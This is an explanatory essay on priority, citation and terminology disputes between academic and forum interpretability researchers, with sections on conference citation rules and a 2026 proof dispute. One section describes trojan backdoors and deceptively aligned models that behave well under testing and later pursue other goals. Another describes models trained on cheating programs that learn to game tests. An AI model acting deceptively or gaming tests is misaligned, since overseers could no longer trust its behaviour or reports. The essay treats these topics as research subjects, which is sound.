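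"Distributed representation", a still older term, is even more ambiguous. *Toy Models of Superposition* borrows a neuroscience example with 16 pictures, made up of four shapes in four colors. A network could use one neuron for each picture, four neurons for shape and four for color, or only four neurons that number the pictures in binary, because four on-off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 possible states. People call both of the last two codes distributed, but only the binary one resembles superposition.

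"Polysemantic" is close to a new name for an old observation, while superposition is a more specific explanation of it. "Rediscovery" fits neither, because Casper himself thought that Olah's group had known about the research on entanglement but hadn't engaged with it. He also found the discussion of earlier work in *Toy Models of Superposition* much more thorough. That paper states that superposition "isn't a novel idea". *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024, traces the modern notion to studies of embeddings by Arora's group and by Gabriel Goh, and calls superposition a subtype of distributed representation.

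Casper had a stronger case about one of Anthropic's methods. In 2022 the company introduced the softmax linear unit, which makes the neurons in a layer compete so that fewer of them mix features. AlexNet, a well-known 2012 image classifier, had already used a form of competition between neurons. Casper said that Anthropic's paper hardly discussed such precedents and so made its technique look newer than it was.

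Neglecting the older work may also have led researchers to miss a useful idea. Accounts of superposition usually treat overlap between features as interference that the network tolerates. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) cites an argument by Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart that overlap between *related* features is useful because it makes a network generalize. Suppose the direction for "dog" is (1, 0) and the direction for "wolf" is (0.8, 0.6). If a later layer learns to respond to dogs with a strength of 1, it will respond to wolves with a strength of 0.8 before it has seen any. According to the 2025 paper, this view had "yet to take hold" among researchers studying features in large language models.

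### Trojans and deceptive models

A trojan is a flaw that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. The model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training and testing because doing so serves some other goal, which it will pursue later. Casper called finding and fixing the two "an almost identical technical problem".

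He explained why in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP. In both cases something triggers the bad behavior, and by assumption ordinary training and testing won't reveal it. Researchers therefore have to work out what a model would do on unusual inputs they haven't seen.

A commenter on the post thought this was "a big stretch". Whether a model is deceptive depends partly on how it reasons, and a deceptive model may not behave very differently from an honest one. Somebody chose the trigger for a planted trojan, so researchers can check whether a tool has found it. Casper had helped develop a benchmark that tests interpretability tools this way. With a deceptive model, researchers have no known answer to check against. Trojans are therefore useful for practice, but a tool that finds them might still miss deception.

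Casper didn't regard this as a major blind spot, since he thought many safety researchers understood the similarity and were doing excellent work on trojans. He was claiming that the two problems are similar, hardly accusing anyone of rediscovery.

### A probe under another name

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, a way to find out from a model's activations which statements it represents as true. They write each question with two opposite answers, such as "Is Paris in France? Yes" and "Is Paris in France? No". A small classifier reads the activations for each version and gives it a probability of being true, p₊ for "yes" and p₋ for "no". Training minimizes

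(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is near zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. The classifier can be trained without labels for which answers are right. But 0.1 and 0.9 also give a loss of 0.01, so the classifier can learn to separate true answers from false ones without identifying which group is true.

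Burns's group called their method a probe. Casper objected that the paper ignored the academic literature on probes. He preferred the name "contrastive probing", and he preferred "self-supervised" to the paper's "unsupervised" because the method needs matched pairs, though he called both complaints nitpicks. He cited a 2021 paper as an earlier example of probing without supervision, but didn't say that it used the same training rule. So the method is a version of an older technique, but Casper gave no evidence that anyone had published this version before.

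A method's name can affect how researchers test it. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that academics found many poorly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Someone who doesn't recognize a new method as a probe may not think to compare its results on trained and random embeddings.

### The defense of reframing

Several readers welcomed Casper's post. One pointed out that causal scrubbing was similar to Geiger's work, which led a causal scrubbing author to admit that they had forgotten to cite it.

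Another reader made the same complaint about causality, saying that forum writers seemed to know little beyond Pearl's older work. That reader had apparently suggested that academic research already covered finite factored sets, a theory of causality developed on the forums. When somebody asked for the exact page, the reader explained that the two theories were different but addressed the same question. Other claims of rediscovery in the thread were similarly narrowed once people examined them.

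A critic strongly downvoted the post, arguing that reframing and reinventing are valuable and that Casper had attacked a weak version of the case for them. Casper asked the critic for the strong version. He later accepted that reframing can be productive but said he saw no sign of it in the examples he had given. He thought the forum's work on superposition had "created generational confusion and insularity".

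The most careful objection was that groups in any large field normally use different words for related things, but that it is a problem if one group is isolated and wastes effort as a result. To show such isolation and wasted effort, the commenter said, Casper needed examples of a paper that claimed something as new when an earlier paper already contained it. The commenter said that people who publish on the same concept seldom do the same technical work.

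Earlier in the exchange, Casper had said that the terminology had confused and limited him, and that disentanglement research had produced valuable methods for training more interpretable networks while the safety community had not. His statements are some evidence of harm, but they don't meet the commenter's standard. The softmax linear unit comes closest to meeting it, but Casper pointed to an earlier use of the same principle, not the same method.

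### How two communities came to study the same models

In *Mechanistic?*, published in October 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe call the division a historical accident, in which mechanistic interpretability moved from computer vision to language without engaging with the researchers already working on language. Computer vision dominated machine learning at the time. Saphra had earlier found that, at a leading 2020 machine learning conference, more than three times as many papers cited the main vision conference as cited any Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference.

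Academics who studied language models had meanwhile built their own venues. The BlackboxNLP workshop started in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at ACL conferences, which added a main track for interpretability in 2020. Newcomers whose reading lists went back only to 2021 or 2022 missed nearly all of this. Even after forum researchers started submitting papers to conferences, they preferred general machine learning venues and new workshops of their own. ACL's restrictions on preprints, since lifted, had also discouraged them from submitting there.

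Saphra and Wiegreffe collected several public complaints, including Belinkov's criticism of Zou's group. Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Another researcher was both excited and concerned to see the mechanistic community "rediscover" a piece of geometry.

These posts show that academics were annoyed, but they don't measure how much work was repeated. At least one post is milder than Saphra and Wiegreffe's summary of it. They list Yoav Artzi among those who said that specific work was "not new", but his post, as their bibliography quotes it, says that an *ability* was "likely not new" and that current models probably have it to a much greater degree.

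Saphra and Wiegreffe also report real advances. Academics had described what individual attention heads do, while research on induction explained how pairs of heads work together. Mechanistic researchers also more often used causal experiments to confirm their readings of attention patterns.

### Why academics adopted the label

Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use. The strictest is the discovery of causal mechanisms inside a model, and a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. The other two are social. One covers work by members of the community that grew up around Olah's term, and the other covers all interpretability research. Andreas wrote in 2024 that the difference seemed to come down to the authors' "social network".

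Academics had practical reasons to accept the broadest meaning. The mechanistic community accounted for much of the field's growth, and using its label was a way to join its discussions. One professor observed that young researchers who hadn't yet started a doctorate were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, had given millions of dollars in grants. Saphra and Wiegreffe also mention the free pizza at student societies that discuss AI risk.

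Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. They warn colleagues not to take that energy for granted, since some alignment researchers already doubted the value of the work and the money could move elsewhere. Researchers can adopt a label for these reasons without reading the other group's papers, and Saphra and Wiegreffe say the shared name had not fully united the field.

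### Shared work since 2025, and a missing count

In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues published a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability. The group included Casper, Geiger and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a co-author of causal scrubbing, so people from different sides of the earlier arguments were now writing together. BlackboxNLP, which had held a panel on the divide in 2023, ran a competition in 2025 based on a mechanistic interpretability benchmark. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) cites one of the entries.

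That August, Goodfire and Anthropic planned a meeting for researchers from universities and industry. Christopher Potts, who had worked with Geiger on interchange interventions in 2020, posted a draft of his contribution beforehand, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). By his account, people in the field were used to reactions ranging from skepticism to dismissal, so by then the two groups also shared outside critics.

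*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey written for a safety audience in November 2026, introduces probes and other methods from academic language research as possible complements to mechanistic analysis, or even substitutes for it. This framing differs sharply from the "traditional interpretability" of 2023. But the complaints have continued. After disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, one forum commenter asked why people still mostly ignored research from outside the self-described mechanistic community.

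Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, conclude that the clash led to "a productive dialogue" and encouraged both communities to combine their methods. They offer no measurement to support this. Nobody seems to have published data on how often the two groups cite each other, or whether they do so more than in 2023.

Such a count would be hard to make. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out that research databases don't list work published on blogs and forums. Many relevant papers also never use the word "mechanistic". When they searched one large database for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning", they found only 23 publications from 2024. Someone would also have to decide which group each paper belongs to. Saphra and Wiegreffe sorted papers by how the lead authors had entered the field and whom they knew. That method becomes harder to apply as people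 from both groups write more papers together.

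## Whether a sketch counts as first, and the rules that decide it

In April 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in a forum post that chat models' refusals of harmful requests depend largely on a single direction in the models' activations. Dan Hendrycks, who had complained about the citations in Turner's steering post a year earlier, soon commented with a message from Andy Zou, the first author of *Representation Engineering*. Zou wrote that a section of that paper "shows exactly this" and that an example published with its code was also closely related. The post had cited neither the paper nor the example.

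Arditi's team replied that it had read the section carefully before writing the post and judged the results distinct, because Zou's experiment had a different aim and used one model, while the post covered many. The team said it hadn't known about the example in the code, which tried a single prompt. Zou answered, in a message that Hendrycks lightly edited, that knowingly leaving out the most closely related experiments generally counts as plagiarism or citation misconduct, though standards are weaker for a blog post. As with causal scrubbing, the two sides disagreed about how similar the earlier work was, but nobody disputed that the authors knew it.

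On April 29 the team apologized for overlooking a related-work section, which it had planned for the eventual paper. It added one that cites Zou's group and removed "Citing this work" to emphasize that the post was informal, but still denied that the two results were the same. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, agreed to cite the paper, and Hendrycks considered the matter resolved as long as the coverage was fair.

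The thread also shows why forum comments can be hard to use as evidence. Hendrycks's comment ends with "This should be cited", but he added that sentence after the team had replied and didn't mark the change. One reader, who knew the team, complained that the edit made an accusation of duplicate work look like a request for a citation, but also thought the post had originally handled credit poorly.

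Nina Rimsky, who had posted her own early work on steering and refusal, thought the new post went beyond both her work and Zou's. She agreed that a paper should cite Zou's group, but said people should be free to post research updates without a complete literature review. Hendrycks accepted this as long as people who post an update don't expect anyone to cite it. "Otherwise there's a race to the bottom", he wrote, in which it makes sense to post daily research notes and "flag plant that way".

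### What an untested idea is worth

Hendrycks's condition combines two obligations that are easier to judge separately. Authors who present work as new should look for similar earlier work, and how hard they look can reasonably depend on whether they are writing a paper or a note. Authors who use somebody's idea should also credit it, however careless that person was about citing others. Arditi's team could lower readers' expectations of the post by removing its citation section, but that wouldn't excuse a later researcher who used an idea from the post without citing it.

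Credit for sketches gives people a reason to share ideas early. Suppose a researcher has an idea that would take her a year to test. If she keeps it secret, she has a 40 percent chance of publishing the first result, because somebody else may think of it too. If she posts it, better-equipped groups will take it up, and her chance falls to 10 percent. Let the total credit for idea and result be 1, and let s be the share that goes to whoever first posted the idea. Secrecy is worth 0.4 to her, and posting is worth

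s + 0.1(1 − s),

which is larger only if s is more than a third. If sketches earn nothing, she does better to keep quiet, and everyone else waits longer for the answer. In *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (2017), the philosopher Remco Heesen used a formal model to argue that scientists who care only about credit will often share partial results, because those results earn credit too.

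Citing a sketch is also a matter of fairness to people who can't afford to run the experiment. A citation takes one line, and it may be all the credit a student without computing power gets for a good idea. A forum writer who urged colleagues to use arXiv in 2022 suspected that someone could add a little to a forum-only post and claim credit for all of it.

Sketches take little effort to write, and someone who posts 50 of them, each with a 10 percent chance of being right, has a better than 99 percent chance that at least one is. If a sketch earned as much credit as a demonstration, that person would get credit for the lucky guesses and lose nothing on the rest, while other people did the work of finding out which were right. Vague proposals would be especially likely to get credit, since more results would seem to confirm them. Researchers would also have to search through all the proposals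 before claiming anything as new, and software can now write them in any quantity.

Counting only papers avoids these problems but creates others. In 2022 Hendrycks offered a rule of thumb that a post probably didn't belong on arXiv unless it had taken more than 300 hours of work. Combined with his view that priority dates from a standard-sized arXiv paper, this would leave most sketches with no claim to priority. Even when the work is finished, turning a post into a paper can take longer than writing the post. Issa Rice did this with a forum post on the case for one kind of alignment research, and logged 89 hours on the conversion after estimating that the post had taken less than 20 hours to write.

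### A proposal in January and an experiment in June

An invented example makes it easier to compare what sociologists, philosophers and patent lawyers have said about who deserves credit. In January, Ana posts two paragraphs proposing that a model trained to admit its mistakes in arithmetic will also admit its mistakes about medicine. She suggests comparing it with an ordinary model on medical questions, but she runs no experiment. In June, Ben's group publishes an experiment on eight models, six of which show the effect. In one version, a member of Ben's group had commented under Ana's post in February, and in the other, nothing suggests that anyone in the group had seen it.

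The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957) that scientists have reasons beyond vanity to fight over priority. Science prizes originality, and a scientist who publishes a finding gives it away and keeps only the recognition. So if Ben's group had read the post, it owes Ana a citation, because it used her idea and a citation is all she can get in return.

If the group hadn't read the post, the coincidence would not have surprised Merton. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), he argued that it is normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 cases, most with two discoverers and two with nine. On this view, Ben's group did nothing wrong, though it should mention Ana once it learns about her.

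Merton was also wary of giving too much credit to forerunners, and quoted Alfred North Whitehead's remark that everything important has been said before "by somebody who did not discover it". In the 1968 edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure*, he distinguished an anticipation, which overlaps with the later idea without drawing all the same implications, from an "adumbration", which only dimly foreshadows it. He criticized scholars who search old texts for adumbrations to belittle new work. Ana named an effect and a way to test it, so her post is at least an anticipation. If she had written only that honesty might spread from one subject to another, it would have been an adumbration.

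Scientists have long wanted credit for ideas they haven't finished working out, and Merton describes how they used anagrams to claim it. Robert Hooke published his law of springs in 1676 as a jumble of letters and gave the solution two years later. The anagram dated his claim without helping his rivals. Ana's post also dates her claim, but it gives everyone the idea, which is a good reason to treat her more generously than Hooke.

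The philosopher Michael Strevens defended a harsher practice in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under the priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets all the credit, and someone who makes it independently a week later gets none. He argues that this makes sense because society benefits from a discovery only once. Suppose two labs pursue different routes to the same vaccine, one with a 50 percent chance of success and the other with 30 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65 percent. If society rewarded both labs for every success, it would pay for 0.8 vaccines on average but benefit from only 0.65. If it rewarded only the first success, it would pay for 0.65.

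Applied strictly, this rule credits Ana with the idea and Ben's group with the finding, whether or not the group had read her post. But Strevens's reason for the rule suggests that Ana's credit should depend on whether anyone used her post. If nobody did, society gained nothing from it, and she deserves little for having written it first. If Ben's group used it, she helped produce the benefit.

US patent law distinguishes conception, the formation of a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", from reduction to practice, which usually means building the invention and showing that it works. For applications filed before March 16, 2013, the first person to reduce an invention to practice normally won priority. A rival who had conceived it earlier could still win if they had worked on it steadily since before the other person's conception.

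A 1994 case about the AIDS drug AZT shows that an untested idea could count as an invention under patent law. Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of treating HIV with AZT, but had tested the drug only on mouse viruses. Government scientists then showed that it worked against HIV in human cells. Two makers of generic drugs argued that those scientists were co-inventors, but an appeals court disagreed for five of the six patents. The company didn't need to know that the drug would work, so long as its idea was complete enough that carrying it out took only ordinary skill.

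Ana might pass that test, since she described both the training and the comparison. A stricter judge might say she had described a result she hoped for rather than a way to get it. She also did nothing after January, so under the old law Ben's group would have beaten her if it had thought of the idea independently. If the group had taken the idea from her, it couldn't have patented the idea, because it wouldn't have been the inventor.

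Since 2013 the filing date has mattered more for patents than the date of conception, but Ana's post could still block a patent by Ben's group. A public description detailed enough for a skilled reader to carry out the idea prevents later applicants from patenting it, even if they haven't read the description. Ana would have a year from the date of her post to apply for a patent herself.

The patent analogy is imperfect, because a patent gives its owner the right to exclude others, whereas researchers can share credit, and nobody could patent a bare finding about how models behave. But the AZT test is more useful for judging sketches than a simple choice between ideas and results. We can look at what Ana's post left for Ben's group to work out. She deserves a large share of the credit if the group only had to follow her plan, but much less if it had to invent the training method or find a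 reliable measure of honesty.

### What four sets of conference rules would require

Conference organizers decide whether reviewers may count a missing citation or comparison against a paper, not who was first. They treat very recent work as "contemporaneous" to protect authors from being scooped while writing. None of the rules below mentions forum posts, so we have to infer how they would apply to Ana's. If we assume for simplicity that each conference had a deadline in June 2026, her post would be too old to count as contemporaneous at any of them.

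Under the *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026), reviewers won't reject a submission because of a comparison with a paper that appeared online after March 1, 2026, though authors should still cite and discuss such papers. "Any paper that influenced the submission" counts as prior work, whatever its date, and authors must cite it. NeurIPS treats arXiv papers and published ones alike, but it is unclear whether a two-paragraph forum post counts as a "paper". The area chair, who oversees the reviewers, makes the finer judgments, including how to date a publication.

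ICML, another large machine learning conference, excuses authors from discussing anything made public less than two months before its deadline. For older papers without peer review, its 2026 instructions call for "good judgment" and defer to the subfield's best practices. That probably favors Ana, because interpretability researchers regularly cite forum posts. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* also requires authors to cite any work by others that they used and any publications that significantly influenced their own work.

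ICLR is the most lenient of the three conferences. The two-month window in its 2026 reviewer guide covers only papers at peer-reviewed venues. Authors don't have to compare their work with papers that exist only on arXiv, and this exemption has no time limit, so read literally it covers a preprint from 2019. ICLR strongly encourages authors to cite any such papers they know about, but reviewers can't reject a paper for leaving out the comparison. In its 2027 author guidelines, ICLR says authors should cite all related work, but this is in answer to a question about citing their own preprints.

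The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) sets the broadest duty to cite. Under its policies, authors should in principle cite all relevant earlier work, however and whenever it became public, and must credit anything that influenced their own. Under its author guidelines, they should also cite sound, relevant research they know of even if it has not been peer reviewed, especially if it influenced their work.

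Enforcement at ACL is much milder. ACL Rolling Review, the association's shared reviewing system, doesn't expect authors to know about all unpublished work, especially if it is recent or rarely cited, or to make detailed comparisons with anything less than three months old. Its reviewer guide treats a missing reference as a real weakness only if the omitted work was published at least three months before the deadline, and ACL Rolling Review doesn't count posting a paper on arXiv as publication. Reviewers should list other missing references under "suggestions".

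| Rules | If Ben's group had read the post | If it hadn't | Could the omission hurt the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Must cite it, if it counts as a paper | Reviewers may still compare the two, if it counts as a paper | Yes |
| ICML | Must cite it | Depends on judgment and the subfield's habits | Yes, though reviewers may consider it minor |
| ICLR | Strongly encouraged to cite it | Excused | No |
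| ACL | Must credit it | Excused | Usually not, but reviewers should point the post out |

The ACL rules come closest to separating the duty to search from the duty to credit. Under them, authors may leave out Ana's post if they didn't find it, but not if they used it. But reviewers can seldom tell whether authors used it. All four organizations hide authors' names from reviewers, so a reviewer who saw the February comment under Ana's post couldn't connect it with Ben's group. Crediting an influence therefore depends mostly on the authors' honesty until the paper appears under their names.

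Ana could still publish her own paper. ICLR doesn't count posting on a website without peer review as prior publication, and NeurIPS accepts work that is already on a personal website or social media. She would need results, though. *A choice of contribution types at NeurIPS 2026* (NeurIPS, 2026) introduced a "Concept & Feasibility" category for very novel ideas too large to validate in a single paper, but according to the handbook, even these submissions need preliminary results and will face a high bar. Her two paragraphs wouldn't qualify, though a trial on one model might.

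Hendrycks's phrase for the danger, "flag planting", also appears in the ACL policies. For deadlines before January 12, 2024, authors couldn't post or update a preprint under their own names from a month before the deadline until the decision. ACL restricted updates to stop authors from claiming an idea with a placeholder and filling it in later. It has since dropped the restriction, so authors can now establish a date for their work by posting a preprint at any time.

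### Two groups that shared a name

In October 2025, two groups handled nearly simultaneous work without a public quarrel. Tan and six co-authors (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) wrote papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. Both papers describe a way to train a model on flawed examples without teaching it the flaw. Tan's group submitted its first version to arXiv on October 5.

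A model trained on programs that cheat by working only on the test they will face normally learns to cheat. If researchers add a request for such cheating to every training prompt and leave it out after training, the model cheats much less. Both groups suggest that the request already makes the model cheat, so training changes its default behavior less. In the experiments by Wichers and colleagues, requests that produced more of the bad behavior before training usually did more to prevent the model from learning it.

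The two groups announced their papers together in a forum post, also called *Inoculation prompting*. According to a footnote, they discovered each other too late to merge the projects, but early enough to agree on a name and coordinate the release. Tan's group proposed the name, as Wichers and colleagues acknowledge in their own summary, where they describe the other group's study as concurrent. The footnote includes thanks to everyone for caring more about impact than "personal accreditation".

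The groups had other people to credit as well. The announcement cites the earlier insecure-code experiments, in which asking for the flawed code had already prevented wider misbehavior. It also cites concurrent work by Ariana Azarbal and others, who applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Azarbal was also a co-author of the paper by Wichers and colleagues, so the projects weren't completely separate. In the comments, a reader pointed out that Vivek Hebbar had suggested a similar experiment in an earlier forum post, *When does training a model change its goals?*

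The comments also contain a good argument against giving the second group no credit. Readers asked what happens when only some of the training examples are bad. A member of Tan's group expected the method to work much less well on mixed data, because a general request for bad behavior had protected only weakly when half of the examples were bad. A member of the other group had success with a request for cheating on a half-and-half mixture of honest and cheating programs. The disagreement gave them an obvious next experiment, which neither paper would have suggested by itself. Strevens's reasoning works best for discoveries that are complete once somebody has made them. An experiment on a few models is rarely complete in that way, so a second group can add a lot even when it arrives at the same idea.

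Coordination was probably easier because both groups had finished experiments, so neither had to ask whether a sketch deserved as much credit as a demonstration. The shared release date also meant that neither could use a few days' lead to claim the whole idea.

### A proof in 88 hours

A 2026 dispute in mathematics shows what can happen when going from an idea to a demonstration takes days. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a prize problem concerns whether a smooth flow can break down. On September 8, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a smooth flow can reach infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

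The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had used the company's coding tool during the previous two months, but OpenAI says his prompts couldn't have influenced its model. The public evidence is mainly the accusation and the denial, which isn't enough to establish borrowing.

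Even if Buckmaster is right, the conference rules would help him little. ICML and NeurIPS require authors to cite publications or papers that influenced them, and his work was neither at the time. ACL's wording is broader, but it still concerns work presented to the community. Merton's reasoning doesn't fit well either, since Buckmaster hadn't yet given his method away in return for recognition. The closest rule is in patent law, where a person who learns a complete conception from somebody else isn't its inventor, even if the conversation was private. But hearing that a rival is making progress with a general approach is much less than learning a complete conception.

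The speed of the proof also undermines an assumption behind the two-month windows. When two similar papers come out within two months of each other, reviewers can usually assume that work on the second began before the first appeared, because reading and copying the first would have taken longer. But an 88-hour search could run sixteen times in a row in two months, so closeness in time is poor evidence of independence for work that agents can do this fast.

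Faster proofs may also weaken the usual objection to crediting a sketch, which is that somebody else did most of the work. If agents can get from a promising method to a finished proof in four days, choosing the method may be most of what a human contributes, and a person who explains it to a competitor gives away more than before. But the same agents can produce thousands of plausible methods, so a dated sketch is weaker evidence that anyone understood which one would work.

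Buckmaster and Alpöge relied on their unpublished method only until November 20, when they released a proof, written with a lot of help from AI, that the breakdown can happen with no outside force. Terence Tao (2026) discussed both that proof and their proof with Matei Coiculescu of a similar breakdown in the related Euler equations. The new theorems are clearly theirs, but don't settle what OpenAI knew in September.
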